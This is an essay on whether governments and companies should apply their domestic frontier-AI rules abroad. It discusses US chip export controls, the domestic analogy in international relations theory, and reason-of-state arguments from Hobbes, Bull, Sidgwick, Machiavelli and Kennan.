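# Should the rules that govern frontier AI at home also govern conduct abroad?

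## The question and the kinds of conduct it concerns

Governments write most of their rules on artificial intelligence for their own territory, and their rules for dealings with other countries may be looser or stricter. A state may forbid a product at home but let its companies sell it abroad. It may also let its own firms freely buy a computer chip that foreign firms can get only with a licence. Companies make similar choices when they decide where to build a model and whose privacy to protect. Philosophers and lawyers argued about such differences long before AI models existed, mostly in debates about war, spying and trade.

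### Frontier AI

The hardest cases concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training and running them. There is no agreed test for which models qualify. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions, including the view that the term is hype. The World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. So a model that needs safety tests under one country's definition may need none under another's,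 even when both governments would say they regulate frontier AI.

A training run is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. The developer's computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, often trillions of numbers, to fit a body of data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a proposal from mid-2025, describes runs that take months and tie up a large share of a company's computing power, and that only a few companies can manage, once or twice a year. Training has to happen in a particular building, with a power supply and a local government. The finished model is a file, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes its owner can copy any number of times without paying for the training again.

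### Authority inside a border and beyond it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory". Outsiders may not interfere with how a sovereign state governs. Scholars of international relations call a system of such states anarchy because there is no authority above them, so a state with a grievance has no police force to call. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, since states trade and form alliances as well as fight.

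Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules for people and conduct. It mostly depends on territory, but governments also claim it over their citizens and companies abroad, and sometimes over goods that left the country years ago. Claims over goods abroad are most common in export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology out of the country or require a government licence first.

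American controls on AI chips show how far a country's jurisdiction can extend beyond its borders. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, announced a new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the office's current term for AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), remote access generally means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. The customer uses the chips over a network. Under the new rule, data centre operators outside the United States have duties to the American government because of the chips they hold.

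The Bureau may not have that power. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau used to advise companies that merely providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and that it had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The Bureau describes the rule more modestly, as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

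### An example with two countries

Suppose country A requires independent safety tests before anyone releases a frontier model, and forbids mass surveillance. Country B has neither rule. A company in A wants to sell B a new model that no independent tester has examined, and then to train its next model in B. A's intelligence service wants to use the new model on B's citizens, for instance to search through their private messages, which it may not do to people in A.

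If A's legislators wrote both rules only for A's territory, none of the three plans breaks A's law. That leaves open whether the legislators should change the law. It also matters why B has no testing rule. B's parliament may have debated one and voted it down, or its government may want one but have no agency able to run the tests. A company that sells the untested model can say "B permits it" in either case, but the excuse is much better if parliament rejected the rule.

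### Two questions that people run together

The question covers two disputes. The first is whether states A and B should be bound toward each other as two citizens of A are, by common rules with somebody to enforce them. The second is whether A's government and companies should treat people and places in B as they must treat those at home. The two are often confused, probably because "the same rules at home and abroad" could describe either.

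A state and its citizens can have different grounds for objecting to another state's conduct. If B's government invites A's intelligence service in, B as a state has no complaint, because it agreed, but its citizens are still under a kind of surveillance from which A protects its own. If instead A's police fly to B uninvited and search a house, with a warrant from a judge in A and every safeguard that a resident of A would enjoy, they treat the householder exactly as they would treat someone at home. B's government would still protest, with good reason, because foreign police have exercised authority on its soil.

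A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other. Someone might want states to live under common laws and courts, and also think each state may look after its own citizens first. These views are compatible, just as parents within a country can obey the same laws as their neighbours and still feed their own children first. Someone else might regard law above states as a fantasy, but still oppose letting a company sell abroad a model it could not lawfully sell at home, because they think an injury in B hurts as much as an injury in A.

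An argument about the duties of states may not apply to companies. Even if a philosopher proved that anarchy frees states from the duties that citizens owe one another, it would not follow that A's company may sell untested software to foreigners. That conclusion would need a further argument about what the company owes to the people who will use the software or live with its effects.

### Four kinds of cross-border conduct

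Cross-border conduct is anything a state or company does in, to or through another country. There are four main kinds for frontier AI, and the case for applying the same rules abroad as at home is stronger for some than for others.

The simplest kind of conduct is exporting, in which a seller sends a model, a chip or a service to a buyer abroad, as A's company wants to do with its untested model. A government can be strict about one of these exports and relaxed about another. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how the American rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips but removed a control on the export of model weights (the trained parameters needed to run a model). That control came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Bureau had already stopped enforcing.

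When a company trains a model abroad, the work moves to another country, but people there may never use the model. The move changes which country's inspectors can enter the data centre and which country's people live near anything that goes wrong in it. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips were able to rent time on them in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia. This is only a partial parallel, because those companies went abroad to reach hardware that a foreign government had denied them, whereas A's company would be leaving behind a safety rule at home.

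The Chinese case also shows that the categories overlap. For the customer, this is computing abroad, but the Bureau treats it as an export problem and requires a licence for the chips that go to the data centre.

Using AI on people abroad covers surveillance, military targeting and anything else in which the system is used on foreigners rather than sold to them. The user would be A's intelligence service. The people affected did not vote for A's government and may have no practical way to bring a complaint in its courts, so the usual domestic checks on a government are weakest for this kind of conduct.

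The fourth kind is unintended harm that spills across borders. Suppose the model that A's company sold to B runs part of B's payment system. It fails, and the failure spreads to banks in A and in a third country that bought nothing. In the other three kinds, somebody decides to act across the border, which raises the question of whether they should have had permission. A spillover may involve no such decision, so the argument is about how much care A and B should have taken beforehand.

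The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, is mainly concerned with spillovers, and its study leaves out military uses. It says frontier AI risks are growing from local problems into ones that cross sectors and borders, and it judges that crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm. It also assessed how prepared 24 countries were as of the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and the exchange of risk information across borders was among the most evident gaps. The assessment rests on public documents, so a government with a good confidential channel to its neighbours could look unprepared. Still, if most countries have no settled way to report an AI incident at home, their neighbours would probably get little warning.

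### Looser abroad, stricter abroad

A government's rules for AI can be looser abroad than at home, or stricter. People who talk of double standards usually mean the looser kind, where a government is careless with foreigners. A's company selling B an untested model is one example, and the European Union's AI Act is another in one respect, because it does not address exports of systems that it bans at home. The American chip rules are a clear case of the stricter kind.

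In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on selling certain advanced chips to China and Macau, though the rules remained much stricter than those for sales at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse license applications with case-by-case review. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could be no more than half of what the seller shipped to customers for use in the United States. The seller also had to show that serving China would not divert factory capacity from American customers.

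The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials fear that buyers will pass them on to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes an exclusion for qualifying users with headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. Two data centres on the same street in Malaysia could therefore face different rules for the same chip, depending on who owns them. The rule treats "abroad" as partly a matter of place and partly a matter of a company's nationality, and an argument for restricting chips by place may not justify restricting them by nationality.

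John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, justified the November rule by saying that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). One can dispute whether China is an enemy, or whether the rule will hold it back, but this reason concerns the buyer and does not apply to an ordinary customer in Ohio. That matters because a difference in treatment is a double standard only if the reason for the rule applies equally to both cases and nothing else justifies treating them differently. The reason for Country A's testing rule is harder to confine to one country. If A's legislators demand tests because an unsafe model can injure people, then it can injure people in B as well, and the company needs some other reason for selling them a model that nobody has tested.

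## The domestic analogy: are states like persons under law?

The case for putting states under common laws usually starts from life inside a country. Neighbours who quarrel over a fence can go to a judge whose rulings the police will enforce, so they don't need to arm themselves against each other. Governments that quarrel over a border have no judge they must obey, so they keep armies. Perhaps a judge and a police force would make governments safe, as they do neighbours. Scholars of international relations call this reasoning the domestic analogy, "domestic" meaning inside a state.

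The analogy bears on the first of the two disputes, whether countries A and B should answer to common rules as two citizens of A do. Suganami (1989), in *The domestic analogy debate*, reports that specialists no longer think it quite respectable to rely on the analogy. They associate it with the League of Nations, which governments founded after the First World War to prevent another, and with E. H. Carr's well-known 1939 attack on the League's approach. Yet Hans Morgenthau, a leading member of the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by power, wrote in 1946 that applying domestic legal experience abroad was "the main stock in trade" of modern international thought.

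### Bull's definition and a broader one

The usual definition of the domestic analogy comes from its best-known critic, Hedley Bull. His essay *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966) describes it as reasoning about states from what happens to people inside a country. People can live together in peace only if they stand in awe of a common power, the argument goes, so states must need one too. The proposed remedy is that "the institutions of domestic society be reproduced on a universal scale".

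In his doctoral thesis, *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*, Hidemi Suganami (1985) examines what that definition covers, including whether a reformer who wants an international court but no international police is using the analogy. Bull's phrase about awe suggests not. In the mid-nineteenth century, the American William Jay proposed even less, an arbitration clause in the next treaty between the United States and France. He defended it by pointing to the citizen who takes a complaint to a tribunal instead of reaching for a weapon. Suganami counts this as a use of the analogy because Jay reasoned from persons to states, even though his proposal created no common power.

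In the book that followed, *The range and types of the domestic analogy* (Suganami, 1989) defined the analogy more widely. On this definition, the analogy assumes that domestic and international affairs are alike in a number of respects, so a proposition that holds within states but is still uncertain between them presumably holds between them too.

Under the wider definition, an argument from the domestic analogy can conclude that states need a rule, whereas Bull's wording requires an institution. One example comes from Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor who became a judge at the International Court of Justice. Private law does not recognise a contract signed under duress, but traditional international law upheld treaties that victors had forced on defeated states. Suganami describes how Lauterpacht called this the "missing link" between the two systems and wanted international law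 to close the gap. Lauterpacht proposed to extend a norm about consent to states, and one can accept that norm without wanting a world parliament.

The word "presumably" also makes the wider definition a weaker claim than the one Bull attacked. On this definition, the analogy gives a reason to expect that a domestic rule will work between states, and that reason holds until someone points to a relevant difference. The claim is therefore harder to refute in general, because a critic has to find the difference that matters for each rule.

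Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), credits Bull with bringing the term "domestic analogy" into general academic discussion, but Suganami found an earlier use in a lecture that Charles Manning gave in Geneva in 1935. Manning, who helped to found international relations as a university subject in Britain, distrusted such analogies. "For once, I'll accept the domestic analogy," he said, before arguing that collective security could work only if enough states were willing to keep it, just as a state lasts only while enough people will put up with it. Suganami doubts it was pure coincidence that someone building a new discipline disliked the analogy. If ideas about domestic politics explained relations between states well enough, the discipline would have had little of its own to teach. That may explain Manning's attitude, though it does not show that he was wrong.

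### Arguments that only look like the analogy

Suganami also thinks Manning was mistaken about his own argument. Any system that people operate, whether a chess club, a kingdom or the League of Nations, will fail unless enough of them are willing to operate it. This follows from what it means for people to run something, so Manning could apply it to states directly, without first supposing that states resemble persons.

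The early writers on natural law, the moral principles they believed reason could discover, did much the same, borrowing freely from Roman law when they wrote about the dealings of kings. But Suganami questions whether they saw this as reasoning by analogy, because they thought these principles bound all human beings, kings included, as members of one community. The analogy came in later, when writers began to picture sovereigns as living side by side without forming a society, and so needed another way to derive the rules abroad from the rules at home.

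One can still hold this older position, and it fits several of the cases in this debate more naturally. A rule against selling untested models to anybody protects buyers in country B as people, whether or not B, as a state, resembles a person.

Proposals for international agencies need the same care. Suganami's example is a body that coordinates economic policy to create jobs in each member country. Its designers may have copied a national planning office, but they are not treating states as persons, because a state cannot be out of work. Similarly, A and B would not be relying on the domestic analogy if they opened a joint laboratory to test frontier models because neither could find enough engineers alone, but they would be if they said that states, like citizens, need an inspector above them.

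### States as the subjects of law, or persons

Those who use the analogy disagree about how much of the domestic order to copy. Suganami separates two basic forms. In one, states keep their sovereignty under a stronger law, and they remain the parties that sue and obey. In the other, states give up their sovereignty and become provinces of a world state, whose law can then apply to persons directly. He places between these a form in which certain fields are handled by bodies that control citizens directly, and national governments keep the rest.

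Suppose the untested model from A damages B's payment system. Under the first form, B could take A before an international court, and A would have to answer for what it had let its company do. A world state could directly order the company to test the model before any sale. An intermediate body might have that power only over frontier models.

A world state may not strictly fit the analogy. If the claim is that states need among themselves what persons need among themselves, the states have to survive to benefit. Suganami recognizes this but includes the world state because both forms would use domestic institutions to govern communities that are now separate. Advocates of the first form have also disagreed about how far to go. James Lorimer, a nineteenth-century Edinburgh professor, wanted an international legislature, courts and an executive. A generation later, Lassa Oppenheim drew on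 the experience of national judiciaries to argue for international courts, including courts of appeal, but he left out the executive and insisted that the result was not like a state.

### The argument in steps

The core of the analogy, in the strong version that Bull criticised, goes like this:

1. Persons with no common power over them are insecure.
2. States stand to one another as such persons would.
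3. So states need what gives persons order, which is a common power with laws, courts and police.

The second step, which is easy to mistake for the whole, is the claim many writers make that states live in what philosophers call the state of nature, the condition of people without a government. *IR and the state of nature* quotes Martin Wight, a colleague of Bull's, as saying that this identification stands "at the heart of international theory itself". But it is only a description. Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher people cite most often for it, accepted it and still denied that states should do anything to leave their condition.

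The first step is a claim about experience, but little experience supports it. Nobody has observed a whole population of individuals living in the condition that Hobbes imagined. Hobbes granted that it had probably never existed all over the world at once. He mentioned peoples in America, but Grewal thinks his only sure example was the behaviour of kings. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought whom Grewal cites, suggests that early modern philosophers first looked at the anarchy among princes and then imagined individuals on that model. If Tuck is right, the comparison originally ran from states to persons, and a writer who now uses it to learn about states may be recovering ideas about states that earlier writers built into it.

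Anthropologists have also described societies that keep order without a government. Bull's *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* mentions ritual, loyalty and the "hue and cry", in which neighbours join to chase an offender because there are no police to call. Members of a small stateless society know one another and expect to keep dealing with one another. In that respect, the world's two hundred or so governments are more like them than like strangers in a city. So the first step needs a qualification. Persons without a common power are often insecure, but how insecure depends on their other ties.

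Bull's criticism of Immanuel Kant raises a further difficulty for the conclusion. Kant described relations between states much as Hobbes had, and then proposed that states agree to a union. But states that trusted one another enough to make that agreement would not be in the condition Hobbes described. Michael Williams, as Grewal reports, replies that if mistrust stops states from making a contract, it should also have stopped individuals from founding states by agreement. This reply works against anyone who accepts Hobbes's account of how states begin, but not against someone who thinks that most states began in conquest.

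### Why Hobbes stopped short

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes compares kings to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. Kings keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring kingdoms, which he calls a posture of war. But he argues that this posture also protects their subjects' work, so it does not bring about "that misery, which accompanies the liberty of particular men".

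The added sentence blocks the inference. A person in the state of nature needs all their strength to stay alive and can neither farm nor trade, while a subject of a watchful king can do both, even with guns on the border. Suganami found that Frederick Schuman, a twentieth-century critic of the system of separate states, had replaced this sentence with an ellipsis when quoting the passage.

Hobbes never recommended a ruler over all rulers. Some modern writers say this is because nobody in the seventeenth century could have created a world government. Grewal finds this explanation weak. Any educated reader of Hobbes's day knew that Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed dominion over the whole earth, and Hobbes could certainly have taken his own argument one step further, so he must have had a reason not to.

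Part of the reason, on Grewal's reading, is that states can wait more safely than individuals can. Hobbes's individuals are more frightened than greedy, and they attack first because they cannot tell who means them harm and a mistake would kill them. A state can learn a good deal about its neighbours' plans, and it can build walls. Hobbes ranked espionage first among a state's defensive needs, ahead of fortresses, weapons and money for emergencies. He also thought wars of conquest were a poor investment and likened them to gambling, from which very few people profit.

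Grewal also argues that Hobbes expected good government at home to bring peace abroad. In a "well-ordered commonwealth", which equals set up calmly and by consent, citizens lose much of the fear and vanity that drive people to fight. A world of such states would have little cause for aggressive war. The contract that remedies disorder within states would then also remedy disorder between them, so a second contract between states would be superfluous.

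The narrower claim, that Hobbes used the parallel to describe the problem but rejected it for the solution, rests on what he wrote and what he left out. The larger claim is a reconstruction, as Grewal acknowledges, because Hobbes never discussed relations between states at length. There is also some evidence against it. In a late dialogue by Hobbes, a lawyer declares that nations can never expect lasting peace because no common power exists to punish them. Grewal discounts the speech because Hobbes wrote the dialogue largely to discredit such lawyers and left it unfinished. But in *De Cive* Hobbes said in his own voice that commonwealths live in a natural state of hostility towards each other.

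Even if Grewal reads Hobbes correctly, domestic order brings peace most reliably when every state has it, and Grewal himself limits the peace to "similarly situated" sovereigns. If state A is calm and well governed but state B is neither, the theory offers A less reassurance. The theory also concerns aggression, so it does not cover accidental spillovers from A to B.

### Bull's objections

Bull adopted Hobbes's qualification and disputed the second step of the argument. He held that people can tolerate more anarchy among states than among individuals, and Suganami sets out four grounds for this view.

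Bull's first reason, which comes from *Leviathan*, is that governments living in anarchy with each other still provide the conditions for a civilised life inside their borders. He also argued in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* that states "have been less vulnerable to violent attack by one another than individual men". Their vulnerability is also less equal, since even the weakest man in Hobbes's account has a fair chance of killing the strongest, while a small state can do little to a great power. Finally, states are much more self-sufficient economically. A person who cooperates with nobody will soon be in trouble, but a large country with its own farms and mines can last a long time.

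Suganami asks for whom the grounds on this list make anarchy tolerable. The first ground concerns how human beings live, while the others treat the state as a large person and concern how well it fares. "Vulnerable" means something different when applied to a state. A single blow can kill a person permanently, whereas Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918. Suganami suspects that Bull should have concluded instead that words such as "vulnerability" do not apply to states and persons in the same sense, so nobody can say which is more vulnerable.

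That correction weakens the analogy, because its second step depends on states being in the position persons would be in, and the comparison is loose. It also removes Bull's claim that states are safer than persons. The remaining question, from his first ground, is how well human beings live under a system of separate states, and a change in weapons can alter the answer.

Bull also argued that states can form a society without a common ruler, which people who favour world government often assume is impossible. States keep embassies in each other's capitals, honour most of their treaties, and recognise common rules of diplomacy because the rules benefit everyone. Kerr (2018), in *Bull, Hedley (1932-1985)*, quotes his later statement that international society "is not as such disproved by the fact of international anarchy". In place of courts and police, Bull relied on what he called the institutions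 of international society: international law, diplomacy, the balance of power, the special role of the great powers, and even war. He included war because it is one way states settle political conflicts and enforce their rights when no court will.

Bull thought a world government might well be worse than a system of many states. It could threaten individual liberty and would have to hold together communities that distrust or hate one another. He saw it as another way of managing violence, with no guarantee of ending it, since the wars it prevented between states could return as civil wars. He judged it reasonable to go on living with the dangers of many states. Supporters of world government rarely answer this judgement about relative risk, because they tend to compare the present system with a world state that works.

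### Unequal and dependent states

The political theorist Charles Beitz, who published a long critique of the Hobbesian picture in 1979, also objected that states are unequal. Grewal puts Beitz's argument alongside a later one by Glen Newey, who holds that obvious differences in strength keep states from striking first out of fear. Hobbes's individuals attack because anyone might kill them, but a great power has no such reason to attack a small neighbour.

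The objection is sound as a criticism of the parallel, but while it explains why a strong state may see no need for a common power, it does not show that a weak one can do without it. If a great power wants a small neighbour's territory, the difference in strength makes the small state's position worse, and its citizens have about as much reason to want a court as anyone in the state of nature. Bull himself granted that some members of international society are less secure than others.

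Bull's point about self-sufficiency is less convincing now than when he made it. In *Order and Justice on an International Scale*, Rolf (2013) notes that whole countries now specialise in particular kinds of manufacturing, trade or finance, and he doubts that states can thrive for long without some cooperation. The American chip controls described above would have little effect if every country could make its own advanced chips.

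Dependence makes states more like persons, who cannot do without one another, so it strengthens the second step of the argument. It strengthens the conclusion less, because states that need each other's goods can also punish each other by withholding them, even without a world police force. This may not be an orderly substitute for law, since the state that controls the scarce good does most of the punishing.

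### Nuclear weapons and the claim that states are safe

The most serious reply to Bull concerns weapons. When he said that states "have been" less vulnerable than individual men, he was describing the record up to his own day. Rolf argues that this record is no longer decisive. In the seventeenth century, a standing army could secure life inside the state, which for Hobbes made rivalry between kings bearable. Rolf says that after total war, nuclear weapons and international terrorism, states cannot protect their citizens in that way.

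Suganami's complaint about the word "vulnerability" does not defeat this reply either. The reply is that the people inside states have lost some of the protection that Hobbes and Bull took for granted, which is not a claim about the life and death of states. Something like Hobbes's equality also returns between two countries with large nuclear arsenals, because the weaker can still destroy the stronger one's cities.

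Several writers have extended the reasoning to a world authority. Even Morgenthau, a leading realist, came to support a global state because of the danger of nuclear war, as Grewal notes. Rolf discusses Alexander Wendt and Daniel Deudney, who both argue on openly Hobbesian grounds that new military technologies give states a security interest in handing those technologies to some kind of global Leviathan. Magnell (2004), in *For Global Federation*, argues from the falling cost of mass killing, which once took huge armies and later took fewer people but a large economy behind them. As the cost falls further, he expects middling states, criminal organisations and religious or ideological groups to acquire the means. Magnell sees the nation state as a response to the vulnerability of individuals, and he thinks a new kind of vulnerability calls for a response on a larger scale.

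His forecast is the weaker part of the case. If the danger comes from small groups, a union of governments helps only to the extent that it can find and stop those groups, and governments can share police information without forming a federation.

Others accept the danger but deny that it leads to a world state. Campbell Craig describes an approach rooted in constructivism, a school that explains world politics by shared beliefs. On this view, nuclear weapons are only objects that nobody has to use, and anarchy is a way of thinking that need not end in major war. Among some European states, war has become hardly imaginable. This is encouraging, but it took two world wars to get there, and a belief that war is absurd protects people only while the leaders on both sides hold it.

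Rolf's conclusion is more limited than his premises might suggest. He thinks Hobbes's logic has worked in one region, Europe. In the 1950s the members of the European Coal and Steel Community set up a High Authority above their own governments, and Rolf argues that their reasons were much like those in *Leviathan*. But he thinks the world as a whole is too different from both a single country and Europe for the same logic to apply. So rejecting Bull's claims about vulnerability and self-sufficiency does not commit a writer to a world authority. The new weapons give considerable support to the second step, that states are badly placed without a common power, but they do not show that such a power can be built or that people would be safer under it.

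### Copying institutions and sharing norms

Most of these objections are to the idea that states need a common power above them. Bull's four grounds explain why people can live tolerably without a world government, but they don't imply that a state may break its word or let its companies injure foreigners. Bull counted international law among the institutions that hold the society of states together, so he almost certainly thought that states need rules.

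Bull did reject some rules, however, so the line between institutions and norms is not entirely clean. The Covenant of the League, the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and the Charter of the United Nations all restrict the use of force between states, as domestic law restricts it between citizens. Suganami reports that Bull thought these restrictions both ineffective and harmful, because they interfered with the balance of power and with war as a means of preserving it. This view rests on more than the difference between states and persons. It also requires a claim about effects, namely that an unenforced ban on force may constrain the states that obey it and leave the others free.

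The lack of a world authority to enforce rules on states is a serious objection to some norms but not to others, depending on what happens to a state that follows the rule alone. If state A forbids its companies to export frontier models that no independent tester has examined, it can enforce the rule with its own inspectors. Its companies may lose some sales, but the rule protects people in state B from the first day, whatever B's government does and whether or not a world court exists. The objection is serious when a rule requires A to stop training more powerful models and B is a hostile rival that might continue. No one could hold B to the same rule, so A could end up weaker than a state it has reason to fear.

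## State morality: do states answer to the same moral rules as persons?

Some writers conclude that a government may drop a rule its rivals ignore. A few go further and hold that the moral rules for private persons never applied to governments. The second view, traditionally called reason of state, holds that a state may do for its security or interest what would be wrong for a private person.

The "morality of states" sounds like reason of state but is almost the opposite idea. On this view, states have rights against one another, above all a right to independence, much as persons do. Someone who believes in reason of state may think that a strong country can rightly occupy a weak neighbour if that makes the strong country safer, while someone who believes in the morality of states thinks the occupation is a crime, roughly as burglary is. A minister can appeal to both ideas, citing national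 security when his own troops cross a border and sovereign rights when a neighbour's troops enter his country. But he can't consistently hold both, because a right to independence doesn't protect states if it gives way whenever another state's interests require it.

### What reason of state claims

In *Public Morality*, an essay he read to a Cambridge club in 1897, Henry Sidgwick tried to say what is unusual about reason of state. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he judged acts by their effects on everyone's well-being. Many serious writers had claimed that the ordinary rules of truthfulness and justice lapse when someone becomes a statesman. Sidgwick pointed out that nobody claims this about doctors or lawyers, though they face moral problems that other people do not.

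Sidgwick distinguished this claim from milder ones. People forgave soldiers love affairs that they would have condemned in a schoolmaster, yet no one argued that the commandment against adultery did not apply to the army. Shopkeepers secretly paid cooks and butlers to win a household's business, but nobody outside those trades defended the practice. In both cases people still accepted the rule, even if they broke it or were lenient with those who did. Historians with nothing to gain, however, defended bad faith by statesmen as a general principle, even on behalf of ancient Rome, which had repudiated a treaty with the Samnites, a neighbouring people.

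The German writer Rümelin, whom Sidgwick quotes, thought the preservation of the state "superior to every moral rule". Sidgwick called this outlook "national egoism". He objected to its end, which was the good of one state whatever happened to everyone else. He did not object to letting the end justify the means, because as a utilitarian he thought nothing else could justify them. Philosophers have defended plain egoism, in which each person looks after himself, but Sidgwick could not conceive of any reasoning to show that a man must sacrifice himself for his country while neither he nor his country owes anything similar to the rest of mankind.

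He also doubted that the exemption would stay limited to relations between nations. He thought a government allowed to cheat for the nation would soon cheat to stay in office, and people who believe that anything goes between nations may decide the same about classes. He noted that in the chronicles of twelfth-century Italy, Parma fought Piacenza, while by the end of the thirteenth century it was fighting Piacenza with the help of Piacenza's own exiles. A country with strong courts might prove his prediction wrong. The missing reasoning is a bigger problem for defenders of reason of state, who have to find some difference between states and persons that would justify the exemption.

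### Necessity

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official who wrote *The Prince*, gave the best-known answer. He argued that a ruler lives among many people who are not good, so he must learn how not to be good and act on that knowledge when necessary. The argument's first premise is that a community can sometimes survive only if its leaders do something that would ordinarily be wrong. The second is that leaders who let it perish to avoid doing wrong themselves have failed in their most important duty. It follows that they may do the wrong thing, and perhaps that they must.

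Hans Morgenthau gave morality a larger role in *Politics Among Nations* than his reputation suggests. He thought a private person may choose to do justice even if it brings ruin, but a government has no right to make that choice for the people in its care. He still thought moral principles applied abroad, but he counted national survival as one of them and wanted statesmen to judge the others by the consequences of acting on them.

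"Necessary" can mean either inevitable or indispensable to some purpose. *Just and Unjust Wars*, by the American political theorist Michael Walzer, argues against a view of war that uses the word in the first sense. As *In Defense of Realism* summarises that view, war belongs to a realm of necessity, where moral judgement makes no more sense than it would about a catastrophe. But war differs from a flood in that a cabinet deciding on war has at least two options. A minister who says "we had no choice" nearly always means that the act was indispensable to some purpose, and one can then ask whether the purpose justified the act.

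Even in Machiavelli's own examples, the purpose that excuses a wrong need not be the state's survival. Sidgwick recounts that Machiavelli admitted it was objectionable for Romulus to kill his brother Remus, but excused the killing by its result. Rome barely existed at the time, so Romulus was not defending it from an enemy.

Whether an act was indispensable is also partly a question of fact, and governments can get it wrong. The main official reason for the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was the danger of weapons of mass destruction. In a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer judges that the invasion was unnecessary because the embargo, inspections and no-fly zones imposed on Saddam Hussein's government after the Gulf War of 1991 had prevented both weapons development and mass murder. He adds that the war looked worthwhile only if one was optimistic about its costs, and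 that leaders have no moral right to such optimism when they impose the risks on other people.

The necessity argument is strong when a community will die unless its leaders act. But most foreign policy concerns trade or influence, and a country's survival rarely depends on something like a favourable fishing agreement.

### The government as agent

The American diplomat George Kennan (1985), in *Morality and Foreign Policy*, gave a reason that covers ordinary business as well as emergencies. A government, he wrote, is "an agent, not a principal". A principal acts for himself, while an agent acts for someone else, as a lawyer does for a client. The argument goes roughly like this:

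1. A government acts on behalf of a national society.
2. Its primary obligation is to the interests of that society, and not to the moral impulses that some of its members may feel.
3. Those interests are basically military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. They come with being a sovereign state and are neither good nor bad.
4. So a government needs no moral justification for pursuing them, and deserves no moral reproach for doing so.

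Much of this is right, since nobody wants a lawyer who gives up the case because she feels sorry for the other side. But the comparison with a lawyer also shows why the argument does not free governments from ordinary morality. A lawyer may put all her effort into one client and leave his opponent to find somebody else, but she may not forge a will for him, even if it would serve his interests. The client may not forge one either, and he can pass on to her only the permissions he has. In the same way, if no citizen may take a foreigner's land by force, a million citizens cannot give their government permission to do so.

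A defender of the argument could reply that governments tax and imprison people, which no private citizen may do, so they cannot have received all their powers from individual citizens. That seems true. But the usual justifications for taxes and prisons concern people who live under the government, enjoy its protection and, in a democracy, can vote it out. People in other countries mostly get none of this. If these justifications are sound, they give a government more authority over its own citizens than over foreigners, the opposite of what reason of state requires.

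Kennan's claim that national interests "have no moral quality" also does little to show that states are exempt from the moral rules that bind persons. Even if a government's aims need no defence, its methods may, just as a man who does nothing wrong by being hungry may do wrong by taking someone else's bread. "Well-being", which Kennan counts among these interests, is a very broad category. It can include cheap oil, but a country without cheap oil only has to pay more for oil, whereas a country that cannot defend itself may cease to exist.

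Almost ninety years earlier, Sidgwick had answered a similar argument about trustees, who look after property for other people. The argument was that a trustee should not take risks with that property that he might nobly take with his own, so perhaps a government should not run risks for strangers that a high-minded person would run. Sidgwick saw some force in this, but only within a narrow range, because trustees are still "bound to be just". At most, the argument shows that they need not be generous at their beneficiaries' expense. He thought morality very rarely required such generosity of states anyway, and that international "knight-errantry" would generally do the world little good.

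Even this excuse weakens if the beneficiaries agree to the generosity. Sidgwick held that public support can make it right for a government to run a risk that would otherwise be wrong, and that private citizens then have a duty to give that support. Kennan reasonably worried about governments that act on the moral feelings of a vocal minority. But a nation can instruct its government to accept a loss for somebody else's sake, just as a client can instruct his lawyer to settle for less.

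The agency argument therefore allows a government to put its own people's interests first, as a lawyer does with her clients' interests, but not to use means that would be wrong for those people to use themselves. Philosophers disagree about how far such special duties to one's own people or clients go.

Kennan wrote that a government is immune from reproach only while its idea of national security is reasonable and it accepts that other countries' security needs are as legitimate as its own. He also regretted supporting the decision, soon after the Second World War, to set up American facilities for secret operations abroad. He would still allow a rare exception, such as the capture of the men who had seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, but he did not want such operations to become routine.

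He feels that regret because secret operations conflict with American traditions and compromise American diplomacy. These are good reasons, but they leave out the people affected by the operations, who would have a complaint even if the operations were consistent with American traditions.

### Standards that nobody shares

E. H. Carr argued in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that the supposedly universal principles of statesmen usually reflect the interests of the powers that proclaim them. Countries satisfied with the status quo, for instance, praise peace because any change would probably leave them worse off. If every moral standard is really some country's policy, there is no impartial standard for a government to answer to.

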